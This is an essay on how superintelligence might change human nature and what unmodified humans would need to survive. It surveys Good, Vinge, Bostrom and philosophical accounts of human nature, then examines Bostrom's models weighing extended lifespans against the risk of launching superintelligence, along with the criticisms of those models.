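# Human nature after superintelligence: what would change, and what biological humans would need to survive

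## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one, but since the 1960s mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have asked what people might become if such machines could redesign bodies and brains, and whether people who stayed as they are could survive.

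Suppose a woman is 70 when superintelligence arrives. Her doctors, drawing on research done by machines, offer to repair the damage of age and give her back the body she had at 30. She accepts. Some years later they offer her a faster mind, through an implant or altered genes, so that she can read a shelf of books in an afternoon and remember them. Later still, they offer her a digital mind. They would scan her brain and build a computer model detailed enough to behave as her brain would, a procedure known as whole brain emulation or uploading. Her younger brother gets the same offers and declines them all.

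The sister's story raises a question about human nature, the traits humans typically have because of what they are (philosophers dispute how to make that exact). If most people choose as she does, ageing, slow thought and having only one body will no longer be typical of the people who exist. Human nature may then have changed, or perhaps only the human condition has, which is the set of circumstances every human has had to face, such as birth, death, need, labour and dependence on others. It is also unclear whether the digital woman is still the sister.

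The brother's story raises the question of what he would need to survive. He needs an AI that leaves him alive and an Earth where he can breathe. He also needs an income in an economy that doesn't need his work, and enough power to stop others from taking it. All of this has to last for as long as he and his descendants live beside people like his sister, who think faster than he does and do not die.

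These are separate matters. Everybody might accept the offers, and humanity would then change beyond recognition without anyone being harmed. People like the brother might live on for ten thousand years, unchanged and comfortable, with no say in anything. Or a machine might kill everyone in the first year, before human nature had time to change.

### The terms

The definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes it as a tentative definition. Because it requires AI to surpass humans in "virtually all" domains, a program that beats every human only at chess or only at mathematics does not qualify. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher bar, applying the term to AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain,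 or even humanity's combined intelligence.

The transition is the period in which people develop superintelligence and it comes to do most of the work of science, production and government. Technological maturity is the state, possibly much later, in which civilisation has developed nearly every capability that physics allows. Rejuvenation might arrive early in the transition, and emulation only towards its end or after it. The distinction matters to the brother because a mature civilisation's ability to house him at trivial cost does him no good if he loses his home and his vote during the transition.

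A biological human is a person who lives as a human organism with a living brain, modified or not. An unmodified human is a biological human whose capacities have not been raised beyond the natural human range. An enhancement is an intervention that raises a capacity above a healthy level or beyond that range, so an implant that gives perfect recall counts as an enhancement, but a hip replacement does not. The boundary is blurred. For example, *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) counts ordinary vaccination as an enhancement of the immune system, which would mean that most people alive today are already enhanced.

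For "posthuman" the standard definition is the one that Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, proposed. A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, and a posthuman capacity is a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
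- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention and also special faculties such as the appreciation of music or humour;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people.

One such capacity is enough, so a man who reached 170 in good health with an ordinary mind and temperament would be posthuman. For healthspan, Bostrom takes 70 as the baseline, because some people already stay healthy and productive to that age, and requires a span greatly beyond it. That baseline is low for a maximum, since a few people are still working in their nineties, and a strict reader would put the threshold well past 100. Bostrom also doesn't specify how much "greatly" is. The definition doesn't mention what a being is made of, so someone can be both posthuman and a biological human, as the sister's and brother's options show.

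| Choice | Biological human? | Unmodified? | Posthuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | Yes | Yes | No |
| One rejuvenation, then ordinary ageing to about 110 | Yes | Arguable: her health at any moment is within the natural range, the total is not | Arguable: depends on "greatly" |
| Repeated rejuvenation to 170 and beyond, ordinary mind | Yes | No | Yes, by healthspan |
| Living brain with far faster thought and memory | Yes | No | Yes, by cognition |
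| Emulation with ordinary human abilities | No | No | Only if copies or repairs keep it going far beyond a human span |

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Posthumanism is a view in cultural theory that holds that humans have no fixed essence and no central place in the world. Bostrom warns in a footnote that the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles uses "posthuman" to mean something completely different from what he means.

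### Where the question came from

Most of the later discussion depends on an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an intelligence explosion. The first step is nearly true by definition. The explosion also requires that each improvement not make the next so much harder that progress stalls, and the definition cannot guarantee that.

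Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought the machine would more likely than not exist before 2000.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned the argument towards the fate of people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but missed its worst consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be a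 tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise in four ways: in single computers, in large networks of computers, through interfaces so close that their users counted as superhuman, or through biological improvements to the human intellect. He called the last two intelligence amplification and thought them probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped they would also be safer, but by the end of the paper he had mostly given up that hope. A reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge conceded that human evolutionary history makes competition deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified person.

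Vinge's remark about speed applies to the sister's second offer. Running a human-equivalent mind faster gives what he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. In his example, a dog's mind run at enormous speed through a thousand years of dog life would probably not produce any human insight. On that view, a sister who was merely faster would still be recognisably one of us. It would be harder to say that of a sister whose mind somebody had rebuilt.

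In Vinge's best case, some humans would become their own successors, and "those who remained unaltered" would be treated benignly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. He offered little reason to expect this kindness beyond a rule he remembered from I. J. Good but could not trace to a source, that one should treat one's inferiors as one would wish to be treated by one's superiors. Vinge admitted that the benefit of following it is hard to state. He was also troubled by what immortality would mean for the enhanced humans. A mind that stays at the same capacity for thousands of years would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, so an immortal has to grow, and after enough growth it may have little fellow-feeling left for the person it started as.

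Vinge thought all this was coming whether or not anyone wanted it. In 2005, Bostrom argued that some of it was desirable. He wrote that transhumanists see human nature as a "work-in-progress" that people can learn to remould. Evolution happened to leave humans with seven or eight decades of life and a three-pound brain, and he saw no reason to suppose that the best ways of living all fall within those limits. He compared humans to chimpanzees, which cannot grasp what they are missing in human life. His conditions for pursuing this included that civilisation avoid destroying itself and that everybody ideally have the opportunity to become posthuman. He also granted that a radically different being might not be the same person as the human it came from, though he thought that adding capacities threatens identity less than taking them away.

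The brother gets less attention in this literature. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, describes transhumanists as wanting individuals to have broad discretion over which technologies they apply to themselves, which leaves the brother free to refuse. Bostrom's 2008 defense of the value of posthuman lives leaves open what would happen to him afterward, because it explicitly sets aside cost, risk and social consequences, including conflict between humans and posthumans. It also tells a story of gradual enhancement in which "you," while still within the natural human range, stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends and find new friends with weightier interests. The story doesn't mention the old friends again, though it follows you to your 170th birthday, when you speak a language, grown out of English, that can express thoughts unaugmented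 humans could not even think.

### How far AI has come

At the start of December 2026 there is still no superintelligence, but AI has advanced towards it faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Two organisations that specialise in computer-checked mathematics certified the proof a day later (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).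 The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is extraordinary work, but a person chose the direction and it covers one domain, while the definition of superintelligence requires virtually all domains. The newest models in mid-November were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in issue *AI #195* of his weekly newsletter, thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends held, but also that they might not. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who consider superintelligence possible as soon as 2027. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of November, also treats superintelligence as still ahead. Every claim about what follows superintelligence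 is therefore conditional, because nobody has observed any of it.

### Why safe AI would leave the question open

Public argument about superintelligence is mostly about whether anyone can make it safe. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. In one, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI dominates all the others; in another, humanity loses control and faces extinction or permanent disempowerment; in the third, AI takes over much of human work and civilisation carries on. In all three, any people left at the end are the same kind of people as at the beginning. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 survey respondents to divide their probability over five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to existential catastrophe, and the respondents put 31% on the two bad ones. The questionnaire likewise had no item on whether people would still be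 human in the present sense after an extremely good outcome.

Yet the sister's offers come from a good outcome. If researchers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match what people want from it, a superintelligence will do the research people request, and people will request medicine. Good medicine for ageing would make people younger, and treatments for failing memory would give researchers much of what they need to improve a healthy one. So the better the AI serves people, the sooner somebody receives the offers and the brother is living among those who accepted.

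The weak point is how many people would accept such treatments. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, although 64% of them said that a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol would be worth it to get there. Because the answers vary so much with the wording, they are poor evidence for any particular number. But they make it unlikely that everyone would refuse, and the brother's difficulty arises even if only a minority accepts. A society could instruct its aligned AI to withhold such treatments, but that would also be a decision about human nature, and the society would have to enforce it against people who are dying.

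Some of the companies building these systems now accept that alignment alone would not be enough. OpenAI writes that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding, and it proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the proposal to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Altman has previously argued for a merger of people and machines. OpenAI says the limits may loosen as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow", but leaves open whether that growth means better tools and education or altered brains. If it includes altered brains, enhancing people becomes one way to justify building smarter machines, and the sister's choices become part of safety policy.

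Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejects any "handover" of society to AI and wants all humans to have greater agency. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz shares this aim but doubts that anyone knows how to achieve it, and he says that ruling out a handover is not a plan. He argues that once an aligned superintelligence exists, strong forces will push people to hand decisions over to it, and that every known alternative looks worse in some way.

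## What counts as human nature, and what would change it

Suppose most people take the offers that the sister took. Two philosophers could agree on every fact about what her doctors did and still disagree about whether human nature had changed, because they use the phrase for different things. Some mean whatever makes a creature human. Others mean the traits most people share, the machinery that produces those traits, or a standard that a human life can meet or miss. Five cases bring out the differences:

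1. Everyone takes a treatment every few years that stops the body ageing. Nobody's genes change.
2. Clinics edit the genes of 1% of embryos, who grow up with near-perfect recall in place of ordinary forgetting and pass it on to their children.
3. Clinics make the same edit in 90% of embryos.
4. Everyone becomes an emulation, and no living human body remains.
5. Bodies, brains and genes stay as they are, but machines raise and teach every child.

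### Essence and descent

The oldest idea is that humans have an essence, a set of properties that all humans have, that nothing else has, and that make them human. The traditional candidate is reason, which is why humans are called rational animals. The idea is attractive because chemical elements work this way. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, and having 79 protons also explains why gold is yellow. A human essence would likewise settle who is human and explain why humans are alike. According to *Human Nature*, the entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars now widely agree that Aristotle, who is usually credited with the idea, did not classify species by such essences. His list of distinctive human features includes speech as well as physical traits such as hair on both eyelids and fleshy buttocks.

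In 1986 the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that evolving species have no essences. Natural selection works only on a population whose members differ, and mutation and recombination keep producing differences. So even if every human alive today shared some trait, their descendants might not. Some people have no legs or no capacity for language, and they are still human. Having a trait is not enough to make a creature human either, since another species might inherit it from a common ancestor or evolve it separately. According to Machery's *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), Hull also rejected the looser requirement that a human have enough of the traits on a list, because anyone who sorts organisms purely by which traits go together can divide them into species in indefinitely many ways.

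On this view, a person belongs to *Homo sapiens* by descent, through a reproductive connection to the rest of the lineage. A creature on another planet that matched a human molecule for molecule would not belong, but Hull thought a synthetic being might if it had children with ordinary people. The people with edited genes therefore remain human, though the species could split if they stopped having children with everyone else for long enough. Universal emulation would end the species, however human the emulations felt, because they are not part of the network of reproduction.

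Hull concluded that there is no such thing as human nature. A philosopher who thinks humans are essentially rational animals reaches similar conclusions by different reasoning. On this view, an essence cannot change, so human nature stays the same as long as rational animals exist, and emulations don't have it because they are not animals.

### Traits that most people share

Philosophers have responded to this problem by defending essences anyway, dropping the notion of human nature, or revising it (Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer, 2014, *Recent Work on Human Nature*). Edouard Machery revises it. He accepts Hull's case against essences and defines human nature as the properties humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Examples include walking on two legs, the capacity to speak, and fear at an unexpected noise. Machery compares a description of human nature to the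 description of a bird in a field guide. On his account, a trait need not be universal or unique to humans, there is nothing wrong with a person who lacks it, and the list of traits can change.

For Machery, a common trait is part of human nature only if the trait itself evolved as a modification of some older trait. Almost everyone believes that water is wet, but this belief doesn't qualify because people learn it from experience. Evolution contributed only indirectly, by giving them the sense of touch with which they learn it. Human shame probably qualifies, since it seems to have developed from an emotion in the last common ancestors of humans and great apes.

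Machery does not discuss engineered traits, but his definition applies to them. If clinics gave 90% of people near-perfect recall, it would not be part of human nature, because it did not evolve, and this would be true even if everyone had it. Ordinary forgetting did evolve, but it would stop being part of human nature because most people would no longer have it. *Human Nature* describes a precedent in dark skin, which in Machery's view stopped being part of human nature 7,000 years ago, if that is when human skin colour began to vary.

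Engineering can therefore remove items from Machery's list but cannot add any. Oddly, human nature would stay the same even if the edit had given nine in ten people a new sense, such as one for magnetic north, without replacing anything. The case for excluding engineered traits also becomes less certain over time. If an edit that started in 1% of people spread to nearly everyone because its carriers had more surviving children, natural selection would be a large part of the reason people had it.

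Machine upbringing could also change human nature under Machery's definition. One of his examples of a trait that might belong to human nature is that both parents invest in their children. If machines raised all children, that behaviour would become rare and no longer count as part of human nature, even though no gene or brain had been altered. One could reply that the real trait is the disposition to care for one's children, which parents would keep even if they had nothing to do. One could say the same of ageing, since people who skipped the treatment would start to age again. Machery's definition fits either reading, and his examples include both behaviours and capacities.

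Machery answers the complaint that this is a "Canada-dry" notion, a name taken from a French advertisement for a ginger ale that looked and tasted like alcohol but wasn't. People wanted a concept of human nature that would define humans, set them apart from other animals and determine what a normal human is like, and his list does none of these. Machery replies that the notion is still useful, because putting a trait on the list rules out the explanation that people have it only through culture or social learning. That is a reasonable defence of a tool for psychologists, but it gives nobody a reason to mind when a trait leaves the list.

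The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who opposes much human enhancement, defined human nature in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and arise from genes rather than the environment. He meant "typical" statistically, so the definition allows for individual variation and avoids Hull's objection to essences. It differs from Machery's definition in where a trait must come from. If genetic engineering gave 90% of people near-perfect recall, that trait would be typical and would come from their genes, so by Fukuyama's definition it would become part of human nature and forgetting would no longer be part of it. Anyone who uses this definition to oppose engineering has to do so early, because once an engineered trait has spread far enough, removing it would alter human nature.

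The weak point of Fukuyama's definition is the line it draws between genes and environment. Genes produce traits only by interacting with the cell, the body and the surroundings, including other people, and the same network of genes can lead to different traits in different conditions. Speech, the sort of trait Fukuyama most wants to include, depends on both a human genome and hearing others talk, so it is unclear which side of the line it falls on.

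### The mechanisms underneath

In 2012 the philosopher Richard Samuels defined human nature as the mechanisms that produce the patterns of thought and behaviour typical of the species. They include the development of the neural tube in the embryo, the systems for vision and memory, and ways of learning that depend on a child's surroundings. Unlike a list of traits, this definition restores an old purpose of the concept, which was to explain why people are the way they are. But it gives no test of who counts as human, so Samuels has to take one from elsewhere.

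Heyes (2018) points out in *Human Nature, Natural Pedagogy, and Evolutionary Causal Essentialism* that Samuels does not require the mechanisms to have any particular origin. An engineered memory system that 90% of people share is therefore as much a part of human nature as an evolved one. Ageing matters less because Samuels's account concerns thought and behaviour, though a cure would also remove whatever slows old people's minds. A good emulation preserves the mechanisms if they are ways of processing information, but not if they are living tissue that works in a certain way.

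Looking at mechanisms is useful when considering how machines might raise children. The psychologist Heyes examined the theory that natural selection gave human infants a set of tendencies that make them easy to teach. Of five supposed tendencies, she found evidence that two are inborn: an attraction to things that respond to the infant's own movements and a preference for high-pitched, emotional speech. Neither seems to have evolved specifically for teaching. Others probably develop through ordinary learning around adults. Babies come to follow a person's gaze, for instance, because it often leads them to something interesting. In experiments from the 1960s and 1970s, children imitated more once adults began praising them for it, and they also began to copy similar actions that nobody had rewarded.

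If Heyes is right, some of the mechanisms children use to learn from others come from the adults around them. A machine with no eyes for a child to follow, or one that praised originality and ignored imitation, might raise children who learned differently from any earlier generation. That would change human nature in Samuels's sense. Such a change is far from certain, because a well-designed machine could look, smile and praise much as parents do, and the studies Heyes cites don't test what happens to children without human carers.

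Heyes combines the two definitions. Like Samuels, she thinks human nature consists of mechanisms, and like Machery, she includes only those that humans have because their species evolved, but she counts the inheritance of culture as part of evolution. This answers the philosopher Tim Lewens's criticism that Machery arbitrarily includes what genes pass on and excludes what people teach each other. Her definition also makes it less predictable whether gene edits would count as part of human nature. Heyes is inclined to count only processes in which variants arise and some of them survive. A single design that a superintelligence gave to everybody would then not count, while an edit that became more common than the alternatives through generations of parents' choices might.

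### A form of life as a standard

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson treat human nature as a standard that people can fall short of. A gardener who says that a rose is doing badly is judging it by how roses live. Foot argued in 2001 that calling a person morally good is the same sort of evaluation, made against the standard of the human form of life. Thompson gave an account of the sentences that describe a form of life. "The domestic cat has four legs" is true although some cats have three, and it would stay true if most cats lost a leg, because it is not a statistic. The account is appealing because it explains how something can be a defect and not merely unusual.

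Thompson also replies to Hull that people do not get their grasp of the human form from biology, because they already presuppose it when they understand themselves as breathing, eating or feeling pain. *Human Nature* objects that this may be just folk biology. People are also quick to believe that races and genders have essences, and that tendency is no evidence that these essences exist.

On this account, if 90% of people had edited memories, the human form would be unchanged and 90% of people would depart from it. It is less clear whether they would be worse off. "Humans grow old and die" sounds like the same kind of sentence as "cats have four legs", which would make people who don't age defective. Yet Rosalind Hursthouse, who works in the same tradition, lists survival and freedom from pain among the ends of a flourishing animal, and a cure for ageing serves both. To condemn or approve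 of the cure, a follower of Foot has to decide, with more than the definition to go on, which true descriptions of human life set standards and which only report how things have gone so far.

Having machines raise children is more troubling on this view than on most others. Alasdair MacIntyre, another Aristotelian, holds that humans flourish by becoming independent reasoners, and that they do so only through years of dependence on other people in a local community. Children raised by machines might become excellent reasoners without such a community. MacIntyre would then have to say whether the reasoning or the community was what mattered.

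Hursthouse concedes that she is speaking of humans as they are now, for a few millennia back and perhaps not much longer into the future. This limit keeps evolution from undermining her ethics. But if the human form can change, enough enhancement may also change the standard for judging humans, and enhanced people would then no longer fall short of it. Martha Nussbaum avoids biology and builds her idea of human nature openly out of ethical judgements about which lives are fully human. Because those judgements come first, it is hard to see what the idea of human nature adds to them.

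### The sceptics

Lewens (2012) argues in *Human nature* that biology supports only a very permissive notion of human nature, as the reliable dispositions of the species as a whole. People have already changed those dispositions many times, so changing human nature in this sense would be nothing new, and the notion gives no guidance on enhancement. Lewens thinks debates about enhancement would go better if nobody mentioned human nature, because people find the Aristotelian picture of it so tempting and that picture has no basis in biological fact.

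Ramsey (2012), in *How human nature can inform human enhancement*, accepts Lewens's criticism of Machery but not that conclusion. For Ramsey, human nature is the pattern of traits within and across people's lives. *Human Nature* gives as examples the links between benzene exposure and cancer, and between suffering abuse as a child and aggression towards one's own children. Knowing such patterns would help someone predict what else will change when clinics change one trait, but it would not settle whether to make the change.

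Allen Buchanan's scepticism concerns ethics more than biology. In a 2009 article he argued that human nature, on any plausible understanding, contains bad traits as well as good, so altering it cannot be wrong in itself. He also argued that people who altered it could still judge what is good, because they already judge human nature by independent standards of goodness. He thought appeals to human nature obscure the debate and that more specific considerations could replace them, such as the value of the capacity at stake. His argument does not depend on a definition of his own or on the others' verdicts on the five cases.

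### Why the verdicts differ

The verdicts below are about whether human nature has changed. A trait counts as present only if people actually show it, and "human" means a member of the species.

| Account | Nobody ages | 1% edited | 90% edited | Everyone emulated | Machines raise all children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed essence (rational animal) | No | No | No | No humans left | No |
| Hull | No such thing; species continues | Species continues | Species continues, unless it splits | Species ends | Species continues |
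| Machery | Yes: ageing drops out | No | Yes: forgetting drops out, new recall does not enter | No humans left | Yes: parental care drops out |
| Fukuyama | Yes: ageing drops out | No | Yes: forgetting drops out, new recall enters | No humans left | Yes, if parental care comes from genes |
| Samuels | Hardly | No | Yes: a new mechanism replaces an old one | Mechanisms may survive, but not in humans | Yes, if children come to learn differently |
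| Foot and Thompson | No: people depart from the form, perhaps for the better | No | No: most people depart from the form | Nobody lives the form | No: children may fall short of it |
| Lewens | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Species ends | Yes, if dispositions change |

Much of the disagreement in the 90% column is about where a trait comes from. Machery asks whether it evolved, Fukuyama asks whether it comes from genes, and Samuels asks neither. Foot and Thompson ignore both a trait's origin and how common it is, so no amount of editing would change their standard.

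The answer in the 1% column is almost always no, because most of these accounts require a trait to be common or typical. None of them specifies how common it must be. If the threshold is half the population, human nature changes on the day the share of edited people rises from 49% to 51%, even if nothing important happens to anyone that day. And if 1% of people had far better memories than everyone else, they might come to run the world without human nature changing.

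### Condition, person and moral status

People often confuse human nature with three other ideas. One is the human condition, which the political theorist Hannah Arendt insisted was distinct. Either can change without the other. If machines did all the work, people with today's bodies and minds would have the same nature in new circumstances. Perfect recall would change people's nature somewhat, even if their circumstances stayed the same and they were still born, needed food, worked and died.

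A person, in the sense that goes back to Thomas Aquinas and Immanuel Kant, is a being that thinks and acts for reasons. Aquinas counted angels as persons, and aliens and artificial agents could also be persons, because the definition doesn't require any particular ancestry. The digital sister can therefore still be a person after she has stopped being human. Some human beings, such as an infant born without most of its brain, are not persons in this sense. Roger Scruton adds that persons hold each other responsible, through indignation, guilt and gratitude. If he is right, an emulation must be able to feel these emotions, or something close to them, as well as reason, to be a person.

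A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Hull asked why people must all be essentially the same in order to have human rights, and nobody has shown that they must. A dog's pain counts for something, although the dog is neither human nor, in Kant's sense, a person. So it would not be permissible to delete emulations merely because they are not human. Showing that they are persons would also not establish that humanity had survived.

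### What an argument about "altered" humans has to show

The claim that ending ageing would fundamentally alter human nature depends on defining human nature as a list of typical traits, as Machery and Fukuyama do. Even then, ending ageing would remove only one trait from a long list. To call the change fundamental, one has to show that much else depends on ageing, and most of what does will belong to the human condition rather than human nature, such as how families are arranged or how soon a person has to choose a career.

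To assess claims about faster or rebuilt minds, we need Samuels's account of human nature in terms of mechanisms. Vinge's dog, whose mind runs at enormous speed, still has the same mechanisms as any other dog. Someone who thinks enhanced people would be different in kind has to show that they would have new mechanisms.

The worry about life without work is most serious if human nature doesn't change and people still want to be useful after nobody needs them.

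Whether humanity would survive universal emulation depends on what has to survive. If it is the species, humanity would not survive, because species membership depends on biological descent, which emulations would lack. Humanity could survive only if what matters is the survival of persons, or of particular people and what they valued.

An argument for preserving human nature needs either a standard like Foot's or a list of typical traits together with a separate reason to think they are worth keeping. Machery's definition provides no such reason, and Buchanan thinks that once we have one, the list is unnecessary.

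The brother's survival requires the least. He only has to go on living as a human organism, whether or not the average person still forgets things. He has most reason to fear the case in which 1% of people have pulled far ahead of him, but on almost every account human nature is unchanged in that case.

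## Ageing and death: what superintelligence could do for living bodies

At 70, the sister is first offered the body she had at 30. Its value to her depends on how the risk of death rises with age. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates grow by a roughly constant proportion with each year of life. In rich countries today, they double about every eight years from the thirties onwards. If the sister has a 1.5% chance of dying in the coming year, her yearly risk will be about 3% at 78, 6% at 86 and 12% at 94.

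Because of this doubling, curing diseases one at a time adds little to life expectancy. If doctors halved the death rate at every age, each person would have the death rate of someone eight years younger, and that rate would keep doubling as they aged. A young adult would gain about eight years. Cancer causes very roughly a fifth of deaths in rich countries, so by the same reasoning a complete cure would give a young adult between two and three more years. A man cured of cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old heart and brain, and one of them will probably fail before long.

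Treating ageing itself is different, as the sister's own numbers show:

| What medicine does for her at 70 | Her yearly risk of death | Average years left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.5%, doubling every 8 years | 18 |
| Cures a disease that causes a fifth of deaths | 1.2%, doubling every 8 years | 20 |
| Halves the risk from every cause | 0.75%, doubling every 8 years | 25 |
| Stops ageing but leaves her body at 70 | 1.5%, constant | 67 |
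| Gives her a healthy body in its early twenties and keeps it there | 0.07%, constant | about 1,400 |

The last figure comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries die each year, and Bostrom uses 0.07% for his estimate. If the risk of death stays constant, the average remaining lifespan is 1 divided by the yearly risk, so 1/0.0007 gives roughly 1,400 years. The ends of that range would give 2,000 and 1,250 years.

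Lifespans would vary widely around 1,400 years. If the risk of death stayed constant, about 7% of people would die in the first century and half within 990 years, while more than a third would live past 1,400. Most would die of what kills people in their early twenties now, mainly accidents and other external causes.

Bostrom calls the estimate conservative because a superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, and because he leaves out emulation with backup copies, which might outlast any body. But the estimate is generous in assuming that the next thousand years will be as safe as a rich country is today. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a war or other disaster that kills everyone would lower the average to about 590 years.

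### Weighing a long life against the risk

Bostrom uses the 1,400 years to ask whether people alive now should want superintelligence, given that it might kill them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, but so will the disease if it is left untreated, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

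His simplest model allows two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, there is a probability *x* that everyone dies at once, and otherwise everyone gets 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%.

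If superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing resists treatment, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good life is before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the two limits rise to 98.6% and 67%.

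Even a life of 400 years would give a limit of 90%, so the exact length of the long life matters less than whether the machine can treat ageing at all. If it can't, age makes a large difference. On this reasoning, if both stand to gain 20 years, a person with 18 years left should accept a risk of up to 53%, and a person with 60 years left only 25%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to want an early launch.

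In practice people could also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Suppose that the risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes after

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years,

or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
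|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% |

A long delay before building superintelligence makes sense only if safety improves at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, people die of old age during the delay for almost no gain in safety, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

Two refinements favour more caution. The first gives distant years less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the nine-year wait in the 5% row becomes 15 years and the risk at launch falls to 23%. (If life after the launch would be far better, though, discounting favours launching earlier.) The second values each extra year a little less than the one before. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot. He takes a moderate rate of decline from health economics, and applying it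 to the simple model lowers the limit from 97% to about 93%.

His later models let the pace of safety work vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a finished system to examine, so many of his cases favour building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before wide release. A treatment for ageing that arrived before superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might be best to wait 50 years for a safer system, because most of them would still be alive to benefit.

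### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. A catastrophe would also prevent every later generation from existing, and many living people care about that. Bostrom says in the paper that he is leaving future generations for separate work. When critics pressed him online, he answered that he was working out one moral view among several and would not endorse it, all things considered. He added that governments give distant generations little weight anyway. That may be true, but a government can neglect the distant future and still care about human extinction.

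Even a little concern for later generations changes the result. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations would wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 16% instead of 32%.

The calculation also doesn't account for how death and long life are distributed. One critic imagined a deal in which 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as when everyone faces a shared 97% risk of dying, yet almost anyone would call the deal monstrous. Bostrom replied that he meant 97% only as the level of risk up to which life expectancy rises, not as an acceptable risk. He also thought that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would leave people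 with very unequal lives.

His reply doesn't deal with unequal access to the medicine. In the model, everyone who survives gets the long life. If only one person in ten got it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77%. But the other nine would be risking their lives for no gain, so their limit should be zero. The formula also doesn't cover outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, because it requires life after a successful launch to have positive value.

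People also want things other than a longer life. Häggström suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of annihilation they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question mad rather than answer 95% or even 1%. Other critics mentioned that people want their children to be happy, or want the world to survive or remain one they can understand. Bostrom discusses love of family, but argues that it roughly cancels out, since the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want their grandparents saved. Häggström replies that this still covers only people who already exist.

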